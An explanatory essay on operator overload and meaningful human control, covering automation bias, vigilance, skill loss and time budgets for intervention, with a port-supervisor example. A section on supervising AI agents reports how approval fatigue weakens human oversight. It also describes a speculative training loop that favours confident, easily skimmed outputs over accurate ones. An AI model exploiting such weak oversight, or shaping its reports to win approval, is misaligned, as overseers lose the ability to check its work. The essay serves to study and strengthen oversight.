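# Operator overload and the loss of meaningful human control

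## What being in control requires beyond being in charge

Operator overload occurs when the person supervising an automated system faces more demands than they can handle properly in the time available. It matters because companies, armies and public authorities often defend automation by pointing to that person. For example, a robotaxi firm has remote staff who can help a stuck car, an insurer has a reviewer who can overturn the software's proposals, and an air-defence crew can hold fire. "Meaningful human control" is the usual name for supervision good enough to support that defence.

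Suppose a container port runs forty driverless trucks at night, and one woman monitors them from a control room. She has a camera feed from every truck and a button that can stop any of them. She usually gets a call for help about every twenty minutes, and needs about half a minute to look at the picture, work out what is wrong and decide what to do. One night fog comes in, and eleven trucks call at almost the same moment. They keep rolling slowly while they wait. At her usual pace, she takes five minutes to get to the last truck. The fourth truck hits a mechanic during its wait of a minute and a half.

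The supervisor had full authority all night, every button worked, and nobody had told her not to press one. But she was in charge of forty machines and could deal with perhaps two of them a minute that night. According to the port's safety file, a trained supervisor can stop any truck at any time. This is true of any single truck, but a supervisor can't stop eleven at once.

An operator supervises an automated system and intervenes when needed, whether in a vehicle, a control room or a review queue. Her workload is the demand that her tasks place on her limited attention, memory and time. She is overloaded when that demand exceeds what she can handle to the required standard in the time available. The standard matters because an operator can often clear a queue by looking less carefully, and one who does so is overloaded even though nothing is waiting. An operator has only nominal control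 when she has the formal authority to intervene but not the time, information or mental capacity to do it properly.

### How "in the loop" moved from engineering to policy

Engineers distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval or input before it acts, as when an insurer's software cannot refuse a claim until a reviewer agrees. A system with a human on the loop, like the one at the port, acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene.

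Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, consider a human to be in the loop only if actions come slowly enough for the human to evaluate each recommendation before approving it. By that definition, a reviewer who receives claims faster than she can read them is not in the loop, although her employer will probably still say she is. Hobbs and Li recommend the on-the-loop arrangement for situations in which human decisions may not be fast enough. That is sensible engineering, but a designer who removes a person from the approval step because people are too slow cannot then count on that person to catch fast failures.

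The loop was originally a literal control circuit. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace it to early work by Sheridan and his co-authors on the supervisory control of remote machines. A sensor sends readings to a controller, which sends instructions to an actuator (such as a motor), and a longer branch of the circuit runs through a person who can monitor, operate or reprogram the whole system. By the 1990s, automation researchers were also using the term more loosely, describing someone who had lost track of what the system was doing as "out of the loop". This loop carried information but no commands. The same is true in everyday English, where a colleague who asks to stay in the loop wants to be kept informed but does not normally expect to act on the information.

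Policymakers then began to cite the human in the loop as a reassurance, without distinguishing the two senses. Wilson and colleagues point to the British government's 2023 white paper on AI, which presents a hospital triage system as reassuring because it makes its recommendations to a human, and to the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires effective human oversight without making clear what that involves. They also describe an incentive for firms to add a person to the process, however little that person does. Some protections in EU data law cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person may take a firm's system outside them.

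Wilson and colleagues object that most deployed decision systems contain no loop for a human to be in. A loan system, for example, takes in information about an applicant from many sources and produces a decision, but nothing routinely flows back to those sources. The phrase "human in the loop" also leaves open who the person is, what they can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in changes anything. Wilson and colleagues call using the phrase to reassure people "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. This is weaker evidence against oversight than it first appears, because a supervisor could lower average performance and still catch the rare disaster.

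The complaint about the metaphor also applies better to loans and insurance claims than to trucks. The port has a real circuit, with camera pictures coming in and stop commands going out, yet the woman in the middle of it was still not in control. Dropping the phrase would remove a false comfort, but we would still need to work out what control consists of.

### From a weapons campaign to a theory of control

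The term "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute over a similar reassurance. In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. A month later, *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British campaigning organisation Article 36, compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" without a qualifier such as "meaningful" excludes almost nothing.

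It therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with three requirements: adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a positive action by an operator to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. It added that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need "specific timely consideration". This condition gives no number of attacks and doesn't mention psychology, but it describes overload, because an operator can still have authority over the attacks when she no longer has enough attention to consider each one.

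That November, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked diplomats in Geneva at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful. By May 2014, "meaningful human control" was a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

The best-known example of a human firing a weapon without controlling it appears in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), which credits it to the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the person lacks control because they know nothing about the target or the consequences. They propose that operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the action is lawful, and be properly trained, and that the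 weapon be properly tested.

They argue against requiring more. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide on a missile shot at an aircraft he cannot see, relying entirely on sensors and computers for information, and they count that as meaningful control. They reject a rival standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which demands full awareness of the target area and a means of calling the attack off, because they say it would rule out weapons as old as the sling. This seems right as far as it goes, since a short time does not in itself rule out meaningful control if the decision is narrow and the person is well prepared. But if the person in Asaro's room got a complete file on every target and the bulb then lit every four seconds, the added information would not improve their control.

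In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the UN meeting of April 2016, Roff and Moyes come closer to that problem. They argue that pressing "fire" when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense. They list a capacity for timely intervention among the key elements of meaningful control, along with predictable technology, accurate information and accountability. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do, and they allow that another system or process may intervene instead of a person.

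Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the slogan into a philosophical account. They start from work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for whom a person is morally responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They give three reasons why being present, or even being able to act, is not enough:

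- A person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter most morally, or may lack the information or options to do anything useful. The button-presser in Asaro's room belongs here.
- A person may make a real difference through deliberate action and yet lack "the psychological capacity to respond appropriately under the circumstances", or have a wrong idea of what the system can do.
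- Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Holding someone responsible without them is unfair, and courts may refuse to do it.

Overload enters the theory through the condition of psychological capacity. The woman at the port meets every condition short of that one. Her button stops the trucks, she presses it on purpose, and the picture of the mechanic was on one of her screens. But she must have the capacity "under the circumstances". Fischer and Ravizza's example of a failure to respond to reasons is an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and cannot go out. He has this incapacity wherever he is. Hers began with the eleventh call and would have ended when the fog lifted, and she would have had ample capacity if she had been watching three trucks. So a certificate or aptitude test cannot settle whether an operator has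 the capacity without knowledge of what else she will have to do at the time.

Applying the idea to workload is an inference from a brief remark, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a related point about commanders. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists six things a commander would have to weigh before releasing an autonomous weapon, including the presence of civilians and the chance that the enemy tampers with the software. Saxon expects the list to burden an "already taxed mental capacity". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that one cannot assume commanders will manage the assessment just because the procedure requires it.

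### Tracking and tracing

The account sets two conditions, and a system has to meet both to be under meaningful human control.

Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by reacting to snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Because a good record can depend on the wrong thing, the test for tracking is whether the system would have behaved differently if the morally important facts had been different.

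They count the human operators as part of the system, which makes the test useful for analysing overload. On a clear night, the port's trucks and their supervisor, taken together, would stop for a man on foot. In fog, with a queue, whether a truck stops depends on its place in the queue, which has no moral importance. Tracking can thus hold at one level of demand and fail at another, even when the software and staff stay the same. The condition also does not require an operator. A truck that halts by itself when its cameras cannot see may track the reasons of the people who designed it or wrote the port's rules.

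Tracing requires that one can follow the system's behaviour back to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. The standard example is a drunk driver. He is unfit to control a car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, the crash would be traced back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's past actions to those of everyone who designs, buys or runs the machine. Operators have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check impossible or unreasonably hard.

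The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the trucks' manufacturer knows that one person cannot answer eleven calls in a minute but considers staffing the port's responsibility, while the port's manager accepts that he is responsible for staffing but believes one person can answer that many calls. Each has only half of what tracing requires, so the condition fails.

### Matching responsibility to ability

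Tracking and tracing are still a long way from a staffing plan. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to close some of the distance with four properties that a design team can work on:

1. The system has an explicit domain of situations in which it may operate, drawn on moral as well as technical grounds, and it stays inside.
2. People and machine have compatible pictures of the task, of the situation and of each other's limits.
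3. The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the machine does to decisions by people who knew that they were responsible.

For overload the property about ability and authority does most of the work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier research on human-machine systems the rule that a person's ability to control should be no smaller than her authority, and her authority no smaller than her responsibility:

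responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability, broadly defined, includes noticing the state of things, getting and analysing information, deciding and acting, as well as the resources for doing so, such as time. A car that alerts its driver only at the last second reduces her ability to control it, however skilled she is. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations has authority but little ability.

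The woman at the port has responsibility for forty trucks and authority over them, but she can't control that many at once. The rule is better read as a limit on what the port may claim than taken literally, because the port could meet it literally by disconnecting most of her buttons and excusing her from those trucks, which would make nobody safer. She can keep all forty buttons as long as neither the safety case nor her job description relies on her using more of them at once than she can.

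Critics doubt that any of this is definite enough to design with. Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". In 2014 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were using the term without saying whether they meant control over weapons, their critical functions or single attacks. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the debate is really about how to divide roles between people and machines, which requires knowing the strengths and limits of both. The vagueness was partly deliberate, since Roff and Moyes wanted the meaning of "meaningful" left open for negotiation. That negotiation has been slow, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition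 and no place for the concept in international humanitarian law.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues answer that their properties are necessary but not sufficient. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, and improving any of them increases that control somewhat. They concede that the properties do not translate directly into design guidelines, and that determining how much of each is enough requires close study of the particular setting.

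That gives the critics much of what they wanted. As a general standard for all machines, the concept is still loose enough that two competent teams could apply it to the same system and disagree. It is easier to apply to overload, which can be measured in a way that moral understanding cannot. One can time how long an operator takes to deal with a call, count how many calls arrive together and compare the two with how long a truck can safely wait. If trucks would have to wait longer than that, the operator lacks the required ability, however "meaningful" is defined.

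### Failures that resemble overload

Oversight also fails for reasons unrelated to excess demand, and those failures need different remedies. Asking what would happen if the port halved the number of trucks helps identify the cause, because an overloaded operator would do better.

An operator with too little to do would probably do worse. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe the driver of a highly automated car who keeps final authority but has nothing to do for most of the journey. She loses track of the road and, over time, some of her skill, and taking work away from her makes the problem worse.

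Halving the fleet doesn't help an operator who lacks information or authority. The person in Asaro's room needs to see what the weapon is pointing at, and having half as many bulbs doesn't show them that. Liu and Xu give the example of a diagnostic tool that blocks corrections from a doctor who disagrees with its result. Even with plenty of time and a perfect view of the scan, she can't change that result.

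Real cases combine these problems. An operator with ten seconds effectively lacks any information that is three screens deep, although an investigator who opens the same screens at leisure will find that the operator "had" it. The woman at the port may well have had too little to do for most of the night and then too much, so a manager who looked only at her average workload would have seen nothing wrong.

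## How overload changes what an operator does

An overloaded operator rarely stops working. The supervisor at the port kept answering calls throughout the fog. A colleague who looked in would have seen a busy, competent woman, since the overload would have shown only in how she answered the calls.

To intervene, the operator has to complete five steps: notice that a truck needs help, understand what is going on around it, decide what to do, send the command, and check that the truck carried it out. Rising demand harms each step in a different way, and a long quiet spell beforehand can make the harm worse.

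### Five steps in the fog

People under pressure tend to look at fewer things, usually the ones that seem most urgent. On an ordinary night, the supervisor glances over the camera feeds between calls, and might spot a truck that hasn't called because its software has mistaken a man for a bollard. During the surge, with eleven calls flashing on her screen, she doesn't look at the other twenty-nine trucks at all.

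Overload next weakens the operator's understanding of what is going on, which researchers call "situation awareness". *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018), a review of research on people who supervise groups of robots, uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. At the port, the supervisor perceives that a truck is creeping along row 14. She comprehends the situation if she also knows that row 14 leads to a repair bay where a mechanic is working, and she projects it if she works out that the truck will reach him in about a minute. According to Endsley, a very high workload can leave people unable to attend to all the information, and their awareness then drops sharply. A hurried operator probably stops projecting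 first, because it takes the most thought. If the supervisor had projected the truck's path, she would have known to answer the fourth call before the first.

Overload shifts the operator's standard of evidence. On a clear night she lets a truck go once she is confident that the lane is empty, but in the fog she lets it go if she doesn't see anyone there. The standard can shift in either direction. If her manager complains about every unnecessary stop, she will probably let trucks through. If her predecessor lost the job over an accident, she will probably stop every truck that calls, which would have been the better policy that night.

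She also drops tasks, such as radioing the mechanics or writing up the previous call. Some of that is sensible, but nobody comes back to a task she drops without a note. The final check is especially easy to drop because nothing prompts it and the next call is already waiting. If a stop command never reached the truck, she would find out only by making that check.

Hussein and Abbass report that people can take a long time to recover their awareness of a task after an interruption, and that constant switching is associated with significantly slower responses and more errors. The supervisor's usual half-minute per call is therefore optimistic for a surge, because she achieves it when calls come twenty minutes apart. If each call took her forty-five seconds instead, the last truck would wait seven and a half minutes rather than five.

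The findings on awareness and switching come from experiments that Hussein and Abbass summarise. The order in which an operator stops doing the steps is an inference from those findings, and it surely varies between people and jobs.

### Why similar tasks get in each other's way

Attention is limited, but some tasks compete for it more than others. The supervisor can listen to the radio while she watches a camera feed, but she can't watch two feeds properly because she can look at only one screen at a time. Mental tasks can compete in a similar way. She can follow a simple spoken message while judging whether two trucks' paths will cross, but to judge another crossing at the same time, she would have to hold a second map in her head. Hussein and Abbass report that multitasking adds to workload particularly when the tasks look or sound alike or need the same mental resources.

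A surge is close to the worst case because it consists of many copies of one task. For the same reason, the number of tasks is a poor measure of workload. An operator watching one camera and answering a phone may cope better than one watching two cameras.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured this competition in a flight simulation. Twenty-four young adults did three jobs at once on a single monitor: they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges for abnormal readings, and pumped fuel between tanks. In some ten-minute blocks, software did one of the jobs. People steered more accurately when the software handled the gauges or the fuel, and reacted faster to the gauges when it handled the steering or the fuel. Fuel management also seemed to improve, but results varied so much between people that this could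 have been chance. Only six people were tested for each job the software took over. The benefit generally shrank with practice, so a trial with beginners may exaggerate how much two tasks will interfere for someone with a year's experience of them.

### Why a busy operator relies on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Heavy load encourages it because each check keeps more vehicles waiting. Suppose each truck that calls for help also sends a guess about its own problem, such as "sensor blocked by fog, lane clear", and the operator needs half a minute to check it. If no other trucks are waiting, the check delays only that truck. If ten more are in the queue, it also delays each of them by half a minute, which adds five minutes of waiting in total. The check is no more likely to reveal a mistake than before, but it causes more delay,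 so even a conscientious operator has more reason to accept the guess unchecked.

An operator on the loop doesn't have to accept anything for the trucks to keep moving. If she runs out of time because she is dealing with other calls, the effect is the same as if she had agreed.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on this. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults, and they had to catch any fault the software missed.

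The 1992 report describes an experiment with the same design in more detail. Its 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, worked through twelve ten-minute blocks with sixteen gauge faults in each. A fault that neither the software nor the participant caught cleared after ten seconds, so participants watching the fuel tanks had little time to notice it. For some participants, the software caught the same number of faults in each of the first ten blocks, either fourteen of the sixteen (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters switched the software off for the last two blocks to imitate a complete failure.

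The two groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block onwards, people with the variable software caught significantly more of its misses than people with the constant software did. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the software failed completely, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up. The 1993 paper also found that when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was.

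The variable group did the same steering and fuel tank tasks just as well and still caught most of the failures, so the constant group must have had attention to spare. Their other tasks gave them somewhere else to look, and because the software behaved the same way in every block, they had little reason to look back at it. Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency. It isn't strictly overload, because the demand was within what people could handle.

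People grew complacent about software that missed seven of sixteen faults, just as they did about the more reliable version, so the cause can't simply be well-earned trust. The experimenters had also told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel because software would be watching the gauges, while telling them to supervise the software, so some of the neglect was obedience. Many real operators get similar instructions, and an employer who tests them with nothing else to do will overestimate how many faults they catch on the job.

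Later reviews support the general finding but complicate it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) list workload, along with the automation's reliability and consistency, among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. They warn that these factors interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists reduced vigilance and uncritical acceptance among the most consistently documented effects in the field, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey.

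A high workload doesn't always make operators rely more on the machine. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, operators with a computer aid still made the decisions themselves and also checked the computer, which added to their work. The system performed worse with the aid than without it.

### When too little happens

That example comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about process plants and flight decks. It draws on other people's studies and includes no new experiment. Bainbridge starts from the premise that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Usually those are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

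Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge states that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need automatic alarms, though these cause problems when too many sound at once. Someone also has to notice when the alarm system stops working, and an operator won't watch it closely after a long period without trouble. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

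The half-hour limit doesn't apply to everyone. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 full-time CCTV operators to watch a 90-minute video and detect four types of behaviour. As a group, the professionals showed no decline. The researchers then added 31 novices and divided the professionals into generalists and specialists by the type of surveillance they did at work. The novices and generalists got worse over time, while the specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved.

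Bainbridge's rule was about a source of information on which very little happens, and surveillance footage may have more happening in it than a row of steady dials. But participants in the CCTV study detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. An employer who tested only for decline would have found none among the 42 professionals as a group, and might have concluded that they were performing well. A separate paper on the same 73 people, *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, describes people drifting in and out of engagement with the task, each managing attention in their own way. This doesn't fit well with the idea that attention runs down at the same rate in everyone.

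An operator can also stay alert and still be unready to act. The "out-of-the-loop performance problem" is the difficulty operators have taking over manually when automation fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system (software that applies rules taken from human experts). After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They concluded that the most likely cause of the low awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. People who read a recommended route may not know the reasons for it, as they would if they had worked it out themselves. Awareness fell less when operators kept more control.

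However, Parasuraman and colleagues found no sustained drop in performance when they handed a task back to people after ten minutes of automation. Ten minutes of not steering is very different from a night of not making decisions, so the two results can both be right. Together they suggest that the length of the quiet period and the kind of work matter more than automation itself.

### Losing the skill, then needing it

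Operators also lose skill over months and years of having little to do. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting with a minimum of actions, while inexperienced ones made the output oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never have.

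The evidence for skill loss from AI is newer and still limited. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy doctors at several centres. After several months of routine work with AI assistance, the doctors' detection of adenomas (growths that can become cancer) fell significantly in procedures without it. This is close to a direct measurement of skill loss, but the study was observational, so something else may have changed over those months. In a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of their own text and did worse when they later wrote unaided. Margondai and colleagues call the overall pattern "convergent rather than conclusive".

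Margondai and colleagues propose a theory, which they haven't yet tested, that distinguishes two things an operator can lack. The first is attention and active engagement, which vary over minutes and hours. The second is underlying competence, which people build through practice and lose over weeks or years. A break may restore attention, but it won't bring back a skill that someone has stopped practising. The researchers accept that people relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, but argue that a sudden takeover doesn't leave time for relearning.

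Bainbridge observes that a manual takeover usually happens because something is wrong, and argues that the operator then needs above-average skill and a lighter load than usual. But taking over adds work. An operator who is out of practice after a long quiet period makes clumsy corrections, then has to correct those, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the last correction.

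An operator who must act within seconds of an alarm also begins without a picture of the situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. They used that time to form predictions and tentative decisions, which an operator can't get from raw readings alone.

Automation can make an operator's workload rise more suddenly by hiding a growing problem. A controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings normal until it no longer can, and only then does the operator learn of the fault. The port's fog may have thickened for an hour while the trucks kept running without help. Then they reached their limit at nearly the same moment, and the supervisor went from no calls to eleven.

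*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk et al., 2023) reviewed fourteen studies, mostly of cars and aircraft, and found support for the familiar view that people perform best at an intermediate workload. It also found that workload peaks when people have to take in information while control is changing hands. An operator who can call on more automation may be too busy to realise when to do so, so it would be unwise to rely on operators to report their own overload.

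### People who supervise AI agents

People who supervise AI agents now face the same problems. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that the user of an agent, while trying to get a job done, must also grant permissions, check the results and foresee what each step might break. The material to check is long, arrives quickly and is scattered across plans, tool calls and pages of machine reasoning. People who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that would have kept users' judgement sharp, so they become less able to spot its mistakes. As the agent becomes more capable, its remaining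 mistakes also become harder to see.

Some of this rests on observation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. For example, they assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. They also lost touch with the code they were supposed to review, and then struggled to fix even simple problems. Other support comes from developers' accounts of boredom and from research on people who use AI for writing or learning, which is not quite the same as supervising it.

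The observed shortcuts could result from too much material, lost skill, or both. Halving the number of agents would help to tell these causes apart, since a developer who still has the skill should go back to reading the code. The most important missing evidence is a study that measures the catch rate of people supervising agents at the beginning and end of a period of months. Mitchell and colleagues also call for more research on this kind of decline.

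They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and the user has to keep track of a plan already under way. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The CCTV specialists kept up their performance for ninety minutes, which suggests that some people can become good at watching. It is less clear how anyone would stay good at judging code without writing any.

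Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that they are not enough, because reading and questioning an explanation takes attention and judgement that the overseer is already short of. An explanation can also be wrong, or lead the overseer to decide too early.

In the most speculative part of their paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe how overload could affect training. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a system did well. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job even harder. This potential loop would require developers to rely on approvals without checking them against anything else.

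### Signs that others can see

Operators may not notice these changes in themselves, but most leave some trace in logs or behaviour. Of the signs below, Mitchell and colleagues propose those that concern review times, disagreement and requests for information, and Bainbridge describes unsteady control. The rest are inferences from the mechanisms above. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate but does not prove that an operator is overloaded.

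| Change in the operator | What it looks like from outside | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed attention | Answers flashing calls promptly, while other people are the first to report problems elsewhere | Deliberate priorities during an emergency |
| Lost situation awareness | Cannot say what a machine will do next; its ordinary actions come as a surprise | A display that hides the machine's plans |
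| Dropped tasks | Calls without a follow-up, gaps in the log, commands that nobody confirmed | Paperwork that serves no purpose |
| Lower standard of evidence | Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same; complex cases take no longer than simple ones | Practice, or a run of easy cases |
| Slow recovery after interruptions | Long pauses on returning to a case; opens the same screens again or repeats steps | Slow software, or new information in the case |
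| Greater reliance on the machine | Disagrees less often as the shift goes on or as cases become more complex; stops asking for more information when the stakes rise | A machine that has improved |
| Declining vigilance | Misses more faults later in the watch, although no more of them occur | Later faults that are harder to see |
| Passive monitoring | Watches the right screen but is slow to make a first decision after a failure | An unfamiliar kind of failure |
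| Lost skill | Overcorrects after taking over, so that the process swings around its target; does worse than before in unaided work | A process that has itself become unstable |

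## Comparing the time an intervention needs with the time there is

Signs of overload appear in logs and behaviour only once an operator is at work. A designer can rule out some operator roles before hiring anyone by comparing the time an intervention takes with the time available.

The first step is to list the interventions that the safety case relies on. The supervisor at the port may have to stop a truck before it reaches a person, tell a waiting truck that its lane is clear, or send one around a spilled load. Each intervention needs its own calculation because the time available differs. A truck parked in front of a spill can wait all night, but the supervisor may have only seconds to stop one rolling towards a mechanic.

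The designer then writes down what would count as a proper intervention in each case. To clear a lane, the supervisor might have to look at a current picture of the whole lane, including the part hidden from the truck's cameras. For an emergency stop, the truck has to stop before it reaches the person, and the supervisor must not achieve this by stopping every truck that calls. Without such a definition, any button press would count as an intervention, and a supervisor who pressed "clear" without looking would have the fastest times.

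### The subtraction

The time budget is the interval between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment at which an intervention still helps. Both ends are easy to misplace. Suppose a truck's log shows that its camera misted up forty seconds before the truck called its supervisor, but nothing changed on her screen until the call. She couldn't have used the earlier sign, so the budget starts at the call. The end of the budget depends on how the designer treats braking, since a stop command only helps once the truck has stopped. The designer can end the budget when the truck must be stationary and count braking as part of the time needed, or end it at the last moment when pressing the button would still work and leave braking out. Mixing the two methods either counts braking twice or leaves it out entirely.

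The calculation is then:

margin = time budget − (waiting + signal delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + effect)

Suppose a slow-moving truck calls ten seconds before it reaches a pedestrian crossing. The supervisor needs less than her usual half-minute, because she doesn't have to find out what is wrong with the truck, only whether to stop it. With invented but plausible figures, the steps might take this long:

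| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The alarm and picture reach the control room | 0.25 |
| She notices the alarm and turns to the right screen | 2 |
| She works out what is in front of the truck | 4 |
| She decides whether to stop it | 2 |
| She presses the button and the truck stops | 1 |
| Total | 9.25 |

That leaves 0.75 seconds, which a small delay such as reaching for her glasses could use up. The total also assumes she is free when the alarm sounds. If she first has to spend fifteen more seconds finishing another call, the margin is minus 14.25 seconds, and the truck is over the crossing before she has looked at it.

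The wait for an operator can grow much longer when calls queue, and in a robotaxi fleet the mobile network adds further delay. An operator who is looking elsewhere can take far more than two seconds to notice a problem. The safety driver was looking away when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

If the margin is negative, the port can't count that intervention as a safeguard, however conscientious the supervisor is. A positive margin means only that lack of time doesn't rule the intervention out. The supervisor may still lack the information or skill to do it well.

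### Why the average response is a poor guide

Suppose the port times several hundred responses to a simpler alarm and finds a median of 5 seconds and a 95th percentile of 12 seconds. A ten-second warning gives the supervisor twice the median response time, but at least one response in twenty would still come too late.

Response times usually have a long tail on the slow side, because people can only be so quick but can be almost any amount slower. Statisticians often describe such times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, which gives the spread of the logarithms:

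σ = ln(12 ÷ 5) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.53

The ten-second limit then lies ln(10 ÷ 5) ÷ 0.53 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations above the middle. Just under 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about one response in ten comes too late. If the alarm went off 300 times a year, the supervisor would respond too late about 29 times.

The port would need a warning of about 17 seconds to reduce late responses to one in a hundred, and about 26 seconds to reduce them to one in a thousand. The second figure assumes that the lognormal curve still fits the very slowest responses, and a few hundred timings are too few to confirm that.

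Adding up the typical times for each step in the table gives a rough typical total but doesn't show how long the slow responses that cause accidents take. Adding up the 95th percentile times usually overestimates the 95th percentile of the total, because an operator is rarely slow at every step at once, although a tired one might be. It is safer to use the table for planning and then time the whole response, from the alarm until the truck stops.

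### How quickly drivers take back control

Most of the measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they need the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. It defined take-over time as the time from a warning, or from the hazard itself, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Times also tended to vary more where the mean was longer.

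Designers can use some of these differences. Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to take-over time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. People who had already done one take-over were about a second faster the next time. Replacing a purely visual warning with a sound or a vibration saved about 1.4 seconds, although only a few experiments tested this.

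The figure of 2.72 seconds is too low to use in the calculation as the time a driver needs. Many of the participants did several take-overs in one experiment, so they had practice that a motorist may not have. The averages leave out people who never reacted, and the times were measured only up to the first intervention, whether or not it was a good one. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers with little time or a high workload responded fast but dangerously, with harsh braking or steering. They state that their analysis can't support a general rule about how much time is safe.

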